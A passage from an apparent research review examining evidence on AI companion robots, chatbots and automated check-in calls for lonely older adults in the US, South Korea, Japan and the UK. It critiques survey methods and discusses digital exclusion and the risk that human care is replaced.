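| Answer | Among the 173 who replied | All 278, if no non-responder benefited | All 278, if non-responders were half as likely to benefit | All 278, if every non-responder benefited |
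|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less lonely with the robot | 80% | 50% | 65% | 87% |
| Better quality of life | 74% | 46% | 60% | 84% |
| Helped to connect with others | 56% | 35% | 45% | 73% |

Even 50% would be a good result for a service that is free to its users. But the table corrects only for people who ignored the survey. The robot gave the survey after at least 30 days, so the 278 don't include anyone who returned the robot in the first month. If 50 people had done so, the worst case would fall to 138 out of 328, or 42%.

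The question was about the time people spend with the robot, so agreement may reflect only temporary relief, like that found in the single-session chatbot experiments.

Novelty is less likely to explain these responses than those in most studies of companions, because respondents had, on average, registered more than nine months earlier and used the robot for about seven months. However, people who tired of the robot are also the most likely to have ignored the survey.

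Among the New Yorkers, 95% felt less lonely, compared with 80% of the wider group. The reason for the difference is unclear, but New York may have counted weaker answers. In the wider survey, the share reporting a better quality of life rises from 74% to 90% if it includes people who said "somewhat better".

The 56% figure is the programmes' main evidence for the bridge hypothesis. Demaitre (2024), in *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics' ElliQ provides companionship*, takes it as a sign that robots can help people engage with one another instead of replacing human contact. But ElliQ makes video calls, so if Mrs Hall used to telephone Ruth and now calls her through the robot, she could truthfully agree that it helps her connect even if they talk no more than before. The published results also give no figure for users who saw less of other people, so they could not show whether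 ElliQ had replaced human contact.

Demaitre's article also wrongly states that the study had "randomized controls". The published paper describes no comparison group and calls for randomized trials. In the same article, Elizabeth Broadbent, a health psychologist at the University of Auckland and the paper's first author, says that Intuition Robotics mainly ran the study, and that the next step would be a trial in which half the participants get ElliQ and half get something else. The Baycrest trial, which has a waiting list, partly meets that description. Intuition Robotics' chief executive, Dor Skuler, is one of the paper's eight authors, which is a reason to want someone else to run the trial, though not to disbelieve the counts.

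### Who receives a robot and who keeps it

According to Demaitre, the study, unlike many others, did not select people by cognitive condition. But at least some of New York's local offices did. WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* (2023) describes the screening in Dutchess County, where case managers rule out people with dementia and ask any carers whether the robot would suit. Results from people chosen this way are weak evidence about those who were turned down.

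Two of the county's screening questions ask how often applicants feel that nobody really knows them well and how often they feel no longer close to anyone. Both closely match items on the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The county therefore measured loneliness before the robot arrived, and could have repeated the questions six months later at almost no cost. Scores would probably improve somewhat even without a robot, since people often apply in a bad month.

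Kang, Kim and Pelish interviewed nine older people who had received a free ElliQ robot from a local office for the aging (*Interaction with ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Companion Robot among Older People*). Seven had kept the robot and two had returned it, partly over privacy. The researchers concluded that ElliQ helped with loneliness but not with physical health. Broadbent and colleagues add that some users were surprised or annoyed that the robot started conversations several times a day.

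The two users in WAMC's report show how differently the same robot, ElliQ, can affect human contact. Rosemary Uzzo, who already led an active life in Westchester, found a Facebook group of other ElliQ owners and was looking forward to organising gatherings with them. Martha Lipham, who uses a wheelchair and lives in a complex for older people in Elmira, liked ElliQ more than the people she played bingo with, and one Thursday she skipped bingo to talk to it. If both women had said in a survey that they felt less lonely, both would have counted as successes despite this difference.

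Allison Marziliano, who studies loneliness at Northwell Health's research institutes on Long Island, told WAMC that the state might need to reconsider how it chooses participants. She said that lonelier people tend to want less conversation with others, so a robot could harm the social life of someone who is extremely lonely. If she is right, a programme that screens for the loneliest people may select those most likely to withdraw. Skuler agrees that the robot is not for everyone. Lipham was fairly sure that ElliQ loved her back, although Skuler says his company designed it to keep reminding users that it is a machine, for example by answering "I love you" with a joke about its processor overheating.

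New York's reasons for the programme were health and cost. Greg Olsen, the agency's director, told WAMC that isolation costs Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, almost $7 billion, and that ElliQ is cost-effective compared with other efforts. The programme cost the state $1.4 million over two years, or about $1,700 for each of the 834 planned robots. But a drop in loneliness does not show that medical bills fell, and the programme has not published any comparison of its users' health costs with other people's.

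### Washington's pilot

Washington's scheme began on a much smaller scale. In March 2023 the Olympic Area Agency on Aging (O3A), which serves four counties in the west of the state, invited older people to apply for a free talking robot, according to O3A and Intuition Robotics' *O3A Project Brings ElliQ Companion Robots to Older Adults in Grays Harbor* (2023). Those who applied were probably keener on having one than other older people in the area.

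*Would you leave grandma with a companion robot?* (Banse, 2023) reports that 20 people received a companion robot for a year, paid for largely with leftover COVID relief money. The agency, directed by Laura Cepoi, assessed their health at the start and planned to do so again a year later. Cepoi hoped to learn whether they had done better "compared to others", which would have been stronger evidence than a satisfaction survey.

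The results that the company put out three years later are of another kind. Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026) cites a report on the pilot's current participants and gives these figures:

| Finding | Share of current participants |
|---|---|
| Found ElliQ useful in improving wellness | 100% |
| Reported reduced loneliness | 95% |
| Found it easy to use | 85% |
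| Felt "safer, less lonely, and less anxious" | 43% |

The second and fourth figures seem inconsistent, because 95% felt less lonely but only 43% felt safer, less lonely and less anxious. Perhaps the 43% had to agree with all three parts of the statement, and many people were less lonely but no less anxious. Or perhaps 43% volunteered the remark in answer to an open question. The release does not give the wording of the question, so readers cannot tell.

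It also does not give the number of people who answered. That number cannot be the original 20, because each person would then count for 5%, and 43% is not a multiple of 5%. A group of 40 would fit all four figures and match the "few dozen" participants in *To stay in her home at 85, she let in AI robot ElliQ* (Saslow, 2026), but this size is only a guess.

Drop-out matters most here because the report covers only current participants. Suppose 100 people start and 22 return the robot, roughly the proportion among Kang and colleagues' nine interviewees. If 95% of the remaining 78 feel less lonely, that is only 74% of those who started. People who dislike a companion tend to leave, so surveys of current users become more favourable the longer a pilot runs.

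The company also reports that participants used ElliQ an average of 60 times a day. They averaged 145 health-related and 130 wellness-related activities a year, which is fewer than one a day combined. Nearly all of the daily interactions must therefore have been something else, such as a greeting, a joke or a question about the weather. These may be what a lonely person wants, but a count of interactions doesn't measure whether they helped.

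Jan Worrell, one of the first 20, lives alone near the end of a remote peninsula. She told Banse that the robot and a medical alert watch had given her the confidence to cancel her deposit on an assisted living place near her daughter in Oregon. This was a success for an agency that wants people to stay at home, and it was what Worrell wanted, but it also meant she would still live more than 100 miles from her nearest relative. According to Saslow, she had sometimes gone several days without seeing anyone. A full account of the robot's effect on her human contact would include the visits and shared meals she might have had in Oregon.

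### What Medicaid is paying for

ElliQ is now available to Washington residents who receive care at home under either of two Medicaid programmes, Community First Choice and Roads to Community Living. Skuler told Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ in Washington* that Medicaid had never fully reimbursed a social AI robot before, and that Washington had not capped the number of eligible people who could have one. He said the pilot's success had persuaded the state. Pluribus News' *As America's population ages, states are looking to AI* reports that Wisconsin, Florida and New York also supply the robot to selected groups through Medicaid or their ageing departments.

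Washington's Department of Social and Health Services (DSHS) defines the "smart care companion" it is buying as a device that engages people with suggestions, cues and reminders for tasks or health-related activities, and gives them access to their community. This definition hardly mentions loneliness. Under it, the state could justify buying ElliQ if the device got people to take their pills on time, even if it did nothing to make them less lonely.

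Washington DSHS's *Community First Choice (CFC)* (2025), the manual in force shortly before the state began covering the ElliQ robot, allows assistive technology that makes a client more independent or "substitutes for human assistance" with a task. It excludes most subscriptions and items solely for recreation, and sets an annual limit of $550. ElliQ costs $60 a month plus a $250 enrolment fee, according to AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*, so a client's first year would cost $970. The state created new payment codes for the robot.

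The manual illustrates "substitutes for human assistance" with a machine that cleans a client's breathing mask, freeing the carer to do other things during the visit. This is milder than the substitution hypothesis, which the phrase seems to suggest. A robot that reminds Mrs Hall to drink her tea could free her carer to sit and talk, or it could lead a case manager to conclude that she needs fewer hours of care. The manual leaves the decisions that determine which happens to staff.

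The agencies say they want to fill gaps. Cepoi told Banse that her rural area has too few workers to rely on people alone, and everyone Banse interviewed said they did not intend robots to replace humans. The Daily World's *Robot could improve health in aging population* reports that local agencies and fire departments also hoped to reduce the strain on emergency services. Skuler makes a financial case to insurers and states. He told Fierce Healthcare that keeping someone out of a nursing home for even one more year improves her life and saves the state money. He also said the company had changed its pitch from what ElliQ does for older adults to the return for whoever pays for it.

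The pilot is weak evidence for such a large decision. It involved a few dozen rural volunteers, at least one of whom drove herself to yoga every week. Community First Choice serves adults of any age who would otherwise qualify for a nursing home or similar institution, and the company expects users to include people with intellectual disabilities. These users may benefit more from a companion than Worrell did because many can't go out, or they may benefit less because they find it harder to use.

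Washington's case managers see a different figure. *Meet ElliQ*, Intuition Robotics' page about the Medicaid programme, states that 93% of users say ElliQ helps reduce loneliness, but does not give the number of users or explain how the company chose them. Such figures can also influence later research. The University of Texas Medical Branch is recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with ElliQ for about eight weeks, and its Sealy Center on Aging says in the recruitment notice that the 95% figure demonstrates the robot's effectiveness. Volunteers who read this may start the study expecting to feel better. The study's leader, Melissa Morrow, does want to hear from people whom ElliQ does not suit, and says that this would be "a finding too".

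### Calls, dolls and smart speakers in South Korea

South Korean programmes depend less on a single product and connect the companion more closely to public health staff. In CareCall, Naver's check-in service, a language model telephones socially isolated people and human operators monitor the calls. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI* (Jo, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) draws on observations of focus groups and interviews with 34 people, including users, operators and developers. It reports that the calls helped to ease loneliness, gave staff a fuller picture of each person and reduced staff workload, but that users, staff and developers expected different things of the system.

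Interviews like these can show why someone values a call, but not how many people the calls help. The finding about workload also leaves the effect on human contact uncertain. An operator who no longer has to make 50 routine calls may spend the afternoon with the three people who sounded unwell, or her employer may add 50 more people to her list.

Hyodol is a doll-like social robot for older people, and the published evidence for it is modest. Zhang and Qin describe a study that sorted Hyodol users into three groups by how they engaged with it. Loneliness and depression scores fell in some groups, but the changes were not statistically significant. Zhang and Qin contrast this with a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom had an AI care robot. Loneliness, isolation and depression improved significantly more in the robot group. A pilot of the LOVOT robot with 15 single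 older adults also found less loneliness after repeated sessions, but it had no comparison group.

The most detailed Korean report, *Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community* (Jang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), followed 100 smart speaker users in Pyeongchang, a rural county, for six months. Their average age was 76 and about two-thirds lived alone. The speaker asked each person a few simple questions every day, and an automated system telephoned them five times in total to ask about their health. Staff at the public health centre followed up with people who stopped responding or seemed to be getting worse.

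Of the 100 participants, 96 finished, three moved away and one died. The typical participant used the speaker on 184 of 214 days, though only two or three times a day, so novelty does not seem to have driven the use.

Selection is a bigger problem. Jang and colleagues identified 556 people who were frail enough and either lived alone or were poor. They excluded 128 for hearing loss, 59 for cognitive impairment and 19 who were close to death. Of the remaining 350, 250 refused. They write that they limited selection bias by including everyone eligible, but that does not help when most eligible people refuse, because the results then describe only the minority who were willing to have a speaker in the house.

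Depression scores fell from 5.7 to 4.0 out of 27, and anxiety scores from 3.0 to 2.2 out of 21. Both changes were statistically significant. The fall in depression was 0.37 standard deviations, far more than the 0.07 that Gou and colleagues found when they pooled randomized trials of companionship systems. The speaker may have worked better than those systems, perhaps because health staff supported its use. But the study had no comparison group, so the 0.37 also includes the effects of whatever else happened in those six months. Participants also answered the questions in person at the health centre that ran the programme, which gave them a reason to answer favourably. The researchers did not measure loneliness.

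The main outcome in Jang and colleagues' study was the burden on family carers, which barely changed. Answers to one of the measure's 22 questions changed noticeably. Carers became less likely to feel that their relative expected help from them as if they were the only person to depend on. With 22 questions, one such result could be chance. If the change is real, a daughter who feels less alone with the responsibility may visit in a better mood, or she may visit less, but the study did not count visits.

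### Records that would show whether visits fell

None of these programmes has published figures on how much human contact its users had before and after the companion arrived. Much of this information already exists, at least for paid care. In Washington, a case manager assesses each Community First Choice client and authorises hours of personal care. The state also uses electronic visit verification, which records when home carers start and finish. Washington DSHS's *2025 HCS Management Bulletins* (2025) include guidance on this system.

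| Record | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised hours of care | Whether case managers allow less human help to clients with a robot | Whether the carer came |
| Electronic visit records | How often paid carers came and how long they stayed | Whether they had time to talk |
| The robot's own log | Calls and messages to family through the robot | Visits and ordinary telephone calls |
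| Attendance at clubs and bingo | Whether users go out less | Contact at home |
| Diaries kept by relatives | Visits and calls from family, and the reasons for changes | Contact with neighbours and friends |

Records of authorised hours and delivered hours are most useful together. If a client's authorised hours fall from ten a week to seven after she gets a robot, someone has decided that she needs less help. If they stay at ten but carers come for only seven, the more likely cause is that the agency could not find staff, which would have happened without the robot too. Researchers would also need to compare robot users with clients of similar age and disability who have no robot, because a statewide budget cut or a shortage of carers would reduce everyone's hours. Clients will presumably start using ElliQ at different times, so researchers could compare early users with people who get one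 a year later.

These records would also test Skuler's financial argument by showing where any savings to the state come from. If people enter nursing homes later and their carers keep visiting, the robot has helped them stay at home without reducing their human contact. But the savings could also come from carers visiting less, which is the loss of contact that Sparrow and Sparrow predicted.

In care homes, the comparable evidence concerns staff time. James Wright of the Alan Turing Institute in London, whose research Banse cites, found that robots in Japanese care facilities often ended up in a cupboard after brief use. Staff had to move them, clean them, start them up and repeatedly explain them to residents, so the robots did not save labour. A robot that takes up carers' time can reduce their conversation with residents even if the manager cuts no jobs.

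Family visits are harder to count, because no agency pays for them. The robot's log could even be misleading, since it would show more calls to Ruth if Mrs Hall simply switched from her telephone to the robot. Washington's payment records would not show that someone like Martha Lipham, who used to play bingo, spent the evening in her flat talking to a robot.

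## Surveys of who uses companions and who is left out

Programme reports from New York and Washington describe people who accepted a robot, while population surveys also cover people who refused one, could not have used one or had never heard of one. These surveys show that very few older people use AI for companionship, and that those who live alone, have little money or are in poor health are more likely than others to be offline.

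### How many older people use AI for company

AARP found in its annual technology survey that 30% of Americans aged 50 and over used generative AI in 2025, up from 18% in 2024. AARP's figure for 2023 was 9%, according to The News International's *Why more retirees are turning to AI chatbots than ever* (2026).

Reported AI use depends on what a survey counts as AI. In the same 2025 survey, only 19% used platforms such as ChatGPT or Copilot. AARP's *Navigating the World of AI* (2026), based on a different survey, reports that 77% had used AI in some form, which could be as little as predictive text on a phone.

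*How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) gives the clearest breakdown by age. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults for it in February 2026.

| Share of US adults | 18–29 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever use a chatbot | 66% | 42% | 23% |
| Use one every day | 31% | 19% | 7% |
| Use one for emotional support or advice | 20% | 4% | 2% |
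| Use one for companionship | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| Very or extremely confident in using one | 31% | 12% | 6% |
| Own a smart speaker | 33% | 36% | 24% |

The two older groups are about the same size in the American population, so roughly 32% of people over 50 use chatbots, close to AARP's 30%. Only about one in 23 chatbot users aged 65 and over uses one for companionship, compared with about one in nine users under 30. The 1% in the table probably represents a dozen or so respondents, so the true share could easily be 0.5% or 2%.

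*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina, gives much higher figures. It classes 17% of internet users aged 50 to 64, and 14% of those aged 65 and over, as "AI companion users", but this category includes anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for amusement, personal advice or role-play. Among companion users of all ages, 66% had used AI to entertain themselves and only 20% had turned to it when lonely. If the 20% figure also holds for older companion users, about 3% of internet users aged 65 and over have turned to AI when lonely.

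It is not always clear who counts as a companion user. Alex Suarez, a 74-year-old retired psychologist interviewed by Newsday, discusses art and literature with chatbots and asks them to help analyse her dreams. She would count as a companion user in the Elon survey, but might not tell Pew that she uses a chatbot for companionship.

In the United Kingdom, 54% of adults use AI tools, and 12% of those use them for conversation, according to *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) from Ofcom, the communications regulator. That is about 6% of all adults. Ofcom found that conversational use was most common at ages 25 to 34, but its announcement gives no figure for people over 65.

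None of these surveys gives separate figures for people over 75, although many companion programmes are aimed at them. Internet use drops steeply at about that age. *Digital Done Right* (2026), by the older people's charity Age UK, analysed 2023–24 data from the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing and found that 5% of people aged 65 to 74 never go online, compared with 19% of those aged 75 to 84. AARP and Elon University also ran their surveys online, so the results exclude people who never use the internet and probably overstate how many older people use AI.

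### Connection, price and skill

Digital exclusion has several layers, and they affect each kind of companion differently.

| What the user needs | Chatbot | Talking robot | Check-in call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Smartphone, tablet or computer | The robot | Any telephone |
| Internet connection | Yes | Usually | No |
| Money | Often nothing | $970 in the first year for ElliQ, unless an agency pays | Usually nothing |
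| Skill | Accounts, passwords, often typing | Little, once someone has set it up | Answering the telephone |
| Hearing and clear speech | Not if typing | Yes | Yes |
| Sight | Usually | Little | No |

To use an AI companion, an older person first needs an internet connection and a device. Of the UK's 13 million people aged 65 and over, Age UK estimates that 4.3 million (about a third) do not use a smartphone and 1.6 million (about an eighth) use no mobile phone at all. ISPreview's *Ofcom Find 6 Percent of All UK Adults Still Do Not Have* (2026) reports that 66% of adults without home internet are 75 or over.

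Older people who live alone, the group companion programmes most often seek, are less likely to be online. According to Rural Services Network's *Digital Shift Could Deepen Inequality* (2025), 30% of older people living alone go online less than once a month or never, compared with 19% of all older people.

Price matters most for robots. Someone who pays for ElliQ herself and keeps it for three years spends $2,410. According to AARP, Americans over 50 spent an average of $756 on all their technology in 2025, less than ElliQ costs in its first year. AARP also asked people over 50 how they would want to get AI for the tasks that mattered most to them. Generally, fewer than one in five said they would pay for it themselves, and most said they would use it only if it were free or covered by insurance.

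Even a free chatbot requires a phone or computer and an internet connection. Good Things Foundation's *Digital Nation 2026* (2026) reports that 2.3 million British households struggle to afford their mobile contract. But according to Age UK, only 11% of older people in England who never go online cite cost. Free internet access would therefore leave most of them with other obstacles.

Lack of skill is the most common reason, given by 49%. In 2023, Age UK reported that about 35% of older people could not connect a device to Wi-Fi and 24% could not open an internet browser. Design also contributes. Three in five Americans over 50 told AARP that technology is not designed with their age in mind.

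Many older people manage with help. Cynthia, a 90-year-old in Age UK's report, has never been online, and her nephew does her banking and shopping. Arvind, who is 79, says that when he struggles with online forms, staff ask whether a grandchild or neighbour could help. Lonely people are less likely to have someone who can help like this, so a companion that a relative has to set up may be hardest to get for those with no relative nearby.

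### Hearing, sight, speech, memory and language

Hearing loss can exclude older people even from the companions that are otherwise easiest to use, such as smart speakers. In Pyeongchang, South Korea, a smart speaker programme identified frail older people and ruled out 23% of them because of hearing loss, before they had the chance to decline.

Poor sight is a greater obstacle to using a chatbot. Among older people in England who never go online, 8% say their vision is not good enough. Larger text or a spoken version may help, but in Age UK's 2023 figures about 26% of older people could not change settings such as font size, volume or voice control. Someone who needs larger text may have to find the setting while the text is still too small to read.

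Speech problems receive less attention. They are not among Age UK's ten listed reasons for being offline, probably because a person can use most websites without speaking. A man whose speech is slurred after a stroke could read the news online but might not be able to complete a check-in call.

Age UK points out that failing memory makes passwords difficult. Memory loss can also make people forget that the voice they hear is an AI companion. Researchers and case managers often exclude people with cognitive impairment, so their results give little idea of how often this happens.

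Evidence is most limited on language and dialect. AARP conducted its technology survey in English and Spanish, and Pew's estimates for Asian Americans cover only English speakers. An 80-year-old in Los Angeles who speaks only Korean would be missing from both, and could not use a companion that speaks only English. Speech recognition software may also misunderstand someone who speaks the national language with a strong regional accent. The surveys do not measure how many older people give up on a companion for that reason.

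### Refusal by choice

Many people who could use AI do not want to. In Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026), 60% of American non-users cited lack of interest as a major reason, 54% cited concern about their personal information, 45% cited distrust of the chatbot's accuracy, and only 29% cited not knowing how to use one. Two-thirds thought they were unlikely to start within a year. These figures cover all ages, but 77% of people over 65 are non-users, so many of the answers came from them.

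Refusal and inability are hard to separate. The Pew percentages add up to far more than 100 because many people had several major reasons. Some people may also tell an interviewer that computers don't interest them because that is less embarrassing than admitting they find them too difficult.

Two British surveys give very different pictures of how many people are offline by choice. Ofcom found that 68% of adults without home internet were not interested or felt no need to be online, according to ISPreview. Among older people in England who never go online, only 24% said in the ageing study that they had no reason to. The groups are not identical, but most people in Ofcom's group were over 65, so the wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. A council might conclude from Ofcom's figure that most offline people had made their choice, but might pay for lessons if it relied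 on the ageing study instead.

Singh, Swarbrick and colleagues (2026) examined why people in the English study did not use the internet more. People over 80 gave reasons much like those of people aged 50 to 64, but rare users gave different reasons from regular users.

### What people expect from a companion

The most detailed survey of willingness to use companions is from Oregon. Clara Berridge and colleagues analysed answers from 825 adults aged 25 to 88, 60% of them over 64, in *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*. They showed participants pictures of two talking robots, one of them ElliQ, and asked whether such a companion would make them feel less lonely if they were lonely.

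| Would it make you less lonely? | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely not | 21% | 28% |
| Probably not | 37% | 48% |
| Probably | 38% | 21% |
| Definitely | 4% | 2% |

About three-quarters of the older group expected no benefit. After the researchers adjusted for health, education and other factors, the odds of a more hopeful answer fell by 2% with each extra year of age, or by about a third over 20 years. When they split the results by education, however, the decline with age was clear only among people with a master's degree. They made up 42% of the sample, so older people in general may be less sceptical than these figures suggest.

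For the second question, participants imagined that they had dementia and that the person who mainly supported them let them believe an artificial companion was human. Among those aged 65 and over, 73% would be uncomfortable with this, compared with 64% of younger participants. Women were less comfortable than men, and people highly confident with computers were more comfortable than others.

Most people in this survey would not have wanted the deception, which matters to relatives who choose for a person with dementia. But the question was about a machine that passes for a human, which is a greater deception than letting someone treat an on-screen dog as a pet. Participants also found it hard to predict their own feelings. In written comments, 16 people expected that if they had dementia they would have no opinion or would not care.

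Forty-five people raised privacy, the most common subject of the comments. Another 32 wrote that machines could not or should not replace human experiences, and some of them feared that care services would find robots cheaper than people. One called artificial friendship "AI jail keeping, not community building".

The survey has two main weaknesses. The participants belonged to an online research panel, about 95% were white, and 84% were highly confident with computers, so it provides little evidence about people who are digitally excluded. They also answered in June 2020, before companions could converse as language models do now.

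A more recent Pew survey, from June 2026, still found limited enthusiasm (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). Among people aged 65 and over, 32% thought chatbots did more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, 11% thought they did more to help and 40% were unsure. People under 30 were more likely to have an opinion but were not much more favourable, with 49% saying chatbots did more to hurt and 23% saying they did more to help.

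AARP found that 38% of people over 50 were interested in AI for emotional support, about half as many as were interested in translation (74%) or safety monitoring (71%). In Pew's figures, far fewer people (2% to 4%) use chatbots for emotional support. Some people may be interested but unable to use a chatbot, and others may have said they were interested without intending to try one.

People's expectations of a companion do not determine how they will feel after living with one. AARP describes an eight-week study of 70 older Americans by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Media Lab, in which overall wellbeing improved with companion robots. But people who join such a study are probably more hopeful than the Oregon panel, and so are the ElliQ users surveyed earlier. Those users' favourable answers are compatible with the Oregon results if most sceptics never accept a robot.

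### Who answers check-in calls in Jeongeup

Some older adults don't take part even in check-in calls, the least demanding kind of companion. In *Who is left behind?*, Choi, Khor and colleagues studied who does not take part among 2,990 people in Jeongeup, a rural area of South Korea with few care resources. All had agreed to receive calls from Naver's CareCall. They were 78 years old on average; 68% were women and 36% lived alone.

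The system called each person 12 or 13 times in three months. The researchers also surveyed participants face to face about their circumstances, health and digital skills. They estimated how each factor related to answering the calls, holding the other factors constant.

About 335 people, or 11.2%, never answered a call. People were more likely to never answer if they lived with others, had lower incomes or had more difficulty with everyday physical tasks.

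The researchers then sorted people into five bands by how many calls they missed, with none in the lowest band and nine to twelve in the highest. Older participants, those living alone and those with more symptoms of depression answered more of their calls, while smartphone owners answered fewer.

The Jeongeup results partly reverse the usual pattern of digital exclusion. People who are older, live alone or have no smartphone tend to use the internet less, but in Jeongeup they answered more calls. Poverty and disability remained barriers, as they are to internet use in England.

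Choi and colleagues do not know why some people never answered, and recommend interviews to find out. Someone with bad hips may not reach the phone before it stops ringing. A woman who lives with her husband may see no need for the calls, and smartphone owners may ignore numbers they don't recognise. Difficulty with dialect is an unlikely explanation, because these people never spoke to the system.

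### Do the loneliest people miss out?

The Jeongeup results are only indirect evidence of whether the calls reached lonely people, because Choi and colleagues do not report how lonely participants were. How often people had contact with family and friends was not related to whether or how often they answered, which suggests that the calls reached isolated people as well as others. People with more symptoms of depression, which often accompanies loneliness, answered more. So among those who signed up, there is no sign that the calls missed the loneliest people, and the calls may have suited those people particularly well.

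The analysis controlled for living alone and depression, which are both closely tied to loneliness, so it may understate the difference between people with many contacts and people with few. More importantly, everyone in the study had agreed to the calls. Lonely people who distrust strangers may have refused them, just as most eligible people in Pyeongchang refused a smart speaker.

The loneliest people are probably less likely than others to have access to chatbots. In the Canadian data that Chamberlain and colleagues analysed, lonely people were poorer and had more chronic illnesses than others. People who are poor or ill are also more likely to be offline. Good Things Foundation reports that 48% of offline adults in the UK are in ill health. The overlap between loneliness and being offline is likely but unproven, because neither source measured both in the same older people.

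Loneliness may also make people more willing to try a companion. In a study from the pandemic, cited in the Oregon paper, lonelier people were more willing to buy a robot. If lonely people are more willing to use a companion but less able to, a survey of users could fail to show that they are being left out. Suppose 10% of lonely older people want a chatbot for company, against 5% of others, but only 40% of the lonely can use one, against 80% of others. If wanting one and being able to use one are unrelated within each group, 4% of both groups will use a chatbot. The survey would show no difference, although 60% of the lonely people who wanted a chatbot had gone without.

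### Losing the human service

A second form of exclusion affects people who already receive human help. If a service moves to AI, those who cannot or will not use the AI may lose the person they used to deal with.

Suppose a council pays someone £30,000 a year to telephone 300 older people every week, or £100 per person. It then introduces automated calls, and 250 people accept them. Keeping the full post for the other 50 would cost £600 per person. A manager short of money may cut the post to a few hours a week, or end it and offer those 50 people the automated calls again. Mrs Hall, who can't hear the automated voice clearly, would then get no call, even if the programme reported that its 250 users were satisfied.

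There appears to be no published case of a care service replacing human calls or visits with an AI companion and leaving those who refused it with nothing. This is only mildly reassuring, because most programmes report results only for people who use the companion, so someone who declined it and later lost a weekly call would not appear in them. The 335 people in Jeongeup who never answered would be most at risk if automated calls replaced human ones, and they were more likely than others to be poor or disabled.

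The closest evidence concerns ordinary online services. Age UK quotes a patient whose doctor's surgery told him it could no longer make appointments by telephone. Elizabeth, a 64-year-old with a clinical degree, describes calling for help and hearing a message directing her online, or waiting on hold so long that the problem could get worse. Banks and building societies have closed 69% of the branches they had in January 2015, yet only 31% of people aged 85 and over in England bank online.

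Age UK also cites England's health safety investigators, who found that digital exclusion can lead to missed appointments and delayed care. These services show that organisations withdraw human contact while many older people still depend on it, although none of them replaced people with an AI companion. The loss could be greater with companionship, because a nephew can book an appointment for his aunt but cannot have her weekly conversation for her.

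## What older people say in interviews, and design features that improve access

Interviews and long home trials show some of the reasons why older people keep an AI companion or give it up. Loneliness scores don't show these reasons, because they only measure how much a person's answers changed. Interviews and trials also identify faults, such as slow replies and misheard words, that designers could fix for people who now struggle to use a companion.

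### Five women who lived with a robot for 18 months

*A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* (Nagata, Satake and colleagues, 2026) followed five Japanese women aged 85 to 90 who lived alone. Three had mild cognitive impairment and two had psychosis that began late in life. Each had RoBoHoN, a small talking robot made by Sharp. The women repeatedly completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale, and the researchers interviewed them and their carers after four months.

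| Age | Loneliness before | At 4 months | At 18 months | Wanted to keep the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | 51 | 43 | 48 | Yes |
| 85 (Parkinson's disease) | 39 | 44 | 35 | Yes |
| 90 | 45 | 29 | 33 | Yes |
| 85 (psychosis) | 47 | 42 | 45 | Yes |
| 86 | 34 | 22 | 26 | No |

The scores did not predict who wanted to keep the robot. The 85-year-old with psychosis was about as lonely at the end as at the start, but by her own account, chatting with the robot took her mind off her troubles. She kept a cooling pack beside it after a comment about the heat. The 86-year-old's score improved by eight points, but she gave up the robot because its conversation was repetitive. Her family had been visiting more and she had been going to her day centre more often, which may explain the improvement.

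In Nagata and colleagues' data, all five women were less lonely after 18 months than at the start, by an average of 5.8 points, although the researchers write that early reductions in loneliness did not last. There was no comparison group, and the pandemic may have affected how much company the women had. The starting scores may also have been unusually high, because the women had used the robot for two to five months and the researchers had taken it away for two months before recording them. If the women missed the robot, part of the later improvement was recovery from losing it.

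People in the interviews also interpreted the same faults differently. The 87-year-old was hard of hearing and felt the robot sometimes "turned away" from her. When it stopped speaking, she sometimes blamed the imaginary animal she believed was persecuting her. The woman with Parkinson's disease made a cushion for her robot but sometimes felt it was watching her. *The Tool, the Pet, the Carer & the Warden* names four ways older people see such robots, and she seems to have seen hers as both a pet and a warden.

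*Improving the Social Well-Being of Single Older Adults* (Tan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with five women in Singapore who had spent a week with LOVOT, the cuddly robot. They often treated it like a child, which the researchers attribute to the women's experience as mothers or grandmothers. In both studies, the team that supplied the robot also asked participants what they thought of it, which may have encouraged polite answers. Neither study included men, and Tan and colleagues recruited through an activity centre that mainly women attended.

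### Slow replies and shallow conversation

The RoBoHoN study ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a newer robot might have offered the 86-year-old more variety. *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (Satake, 2026) describes a study of a robot that did use a language model. Seventeen older people in London tried it in focus groups. In Osaka, eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment used it at home for a week, then gave interviews.

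Participants thought the robot could support lonely people, but they complained about slow replies, awkward turn-taking and conversation that lacked depth. They also worried about privacy, who would have access to such robots and the loss of human contact. The study examined whether people found the robot acceptable, so it does not show whether the robot relieved loneliness. The researchers sorted the Osaka comments under themes drawn from the larger London group, which may have obscured concerns particular to people with memory problems.

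Researchers then tried to fix the delays. *Focus group-led refinement of an LLM-enabled companion robot for older people* reports two rounds of tests with a tabletop robot called Sota, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the second round, the robot processed speech as it arrived and gave simpler signals about whose turn it was to speak. Seventeen people completed both rounds.

| | First round | Second round |
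|---|---|---|
| Typical delay before a reply | 9.8 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
| Share of the user's words missing from the transcript | 37% | 7% |
| Usability score (0–100) | 56.2 | 66.9 |

Participants found the second version smoother, though practice may account for some of the higher usability score. The robot no longer missed a third of what they said, but they still reported interruptions, superficial conversation and only a modest sense of companionship. The researchers suggest adding shared memories, a personality suited to the user's age and more reciprocity.

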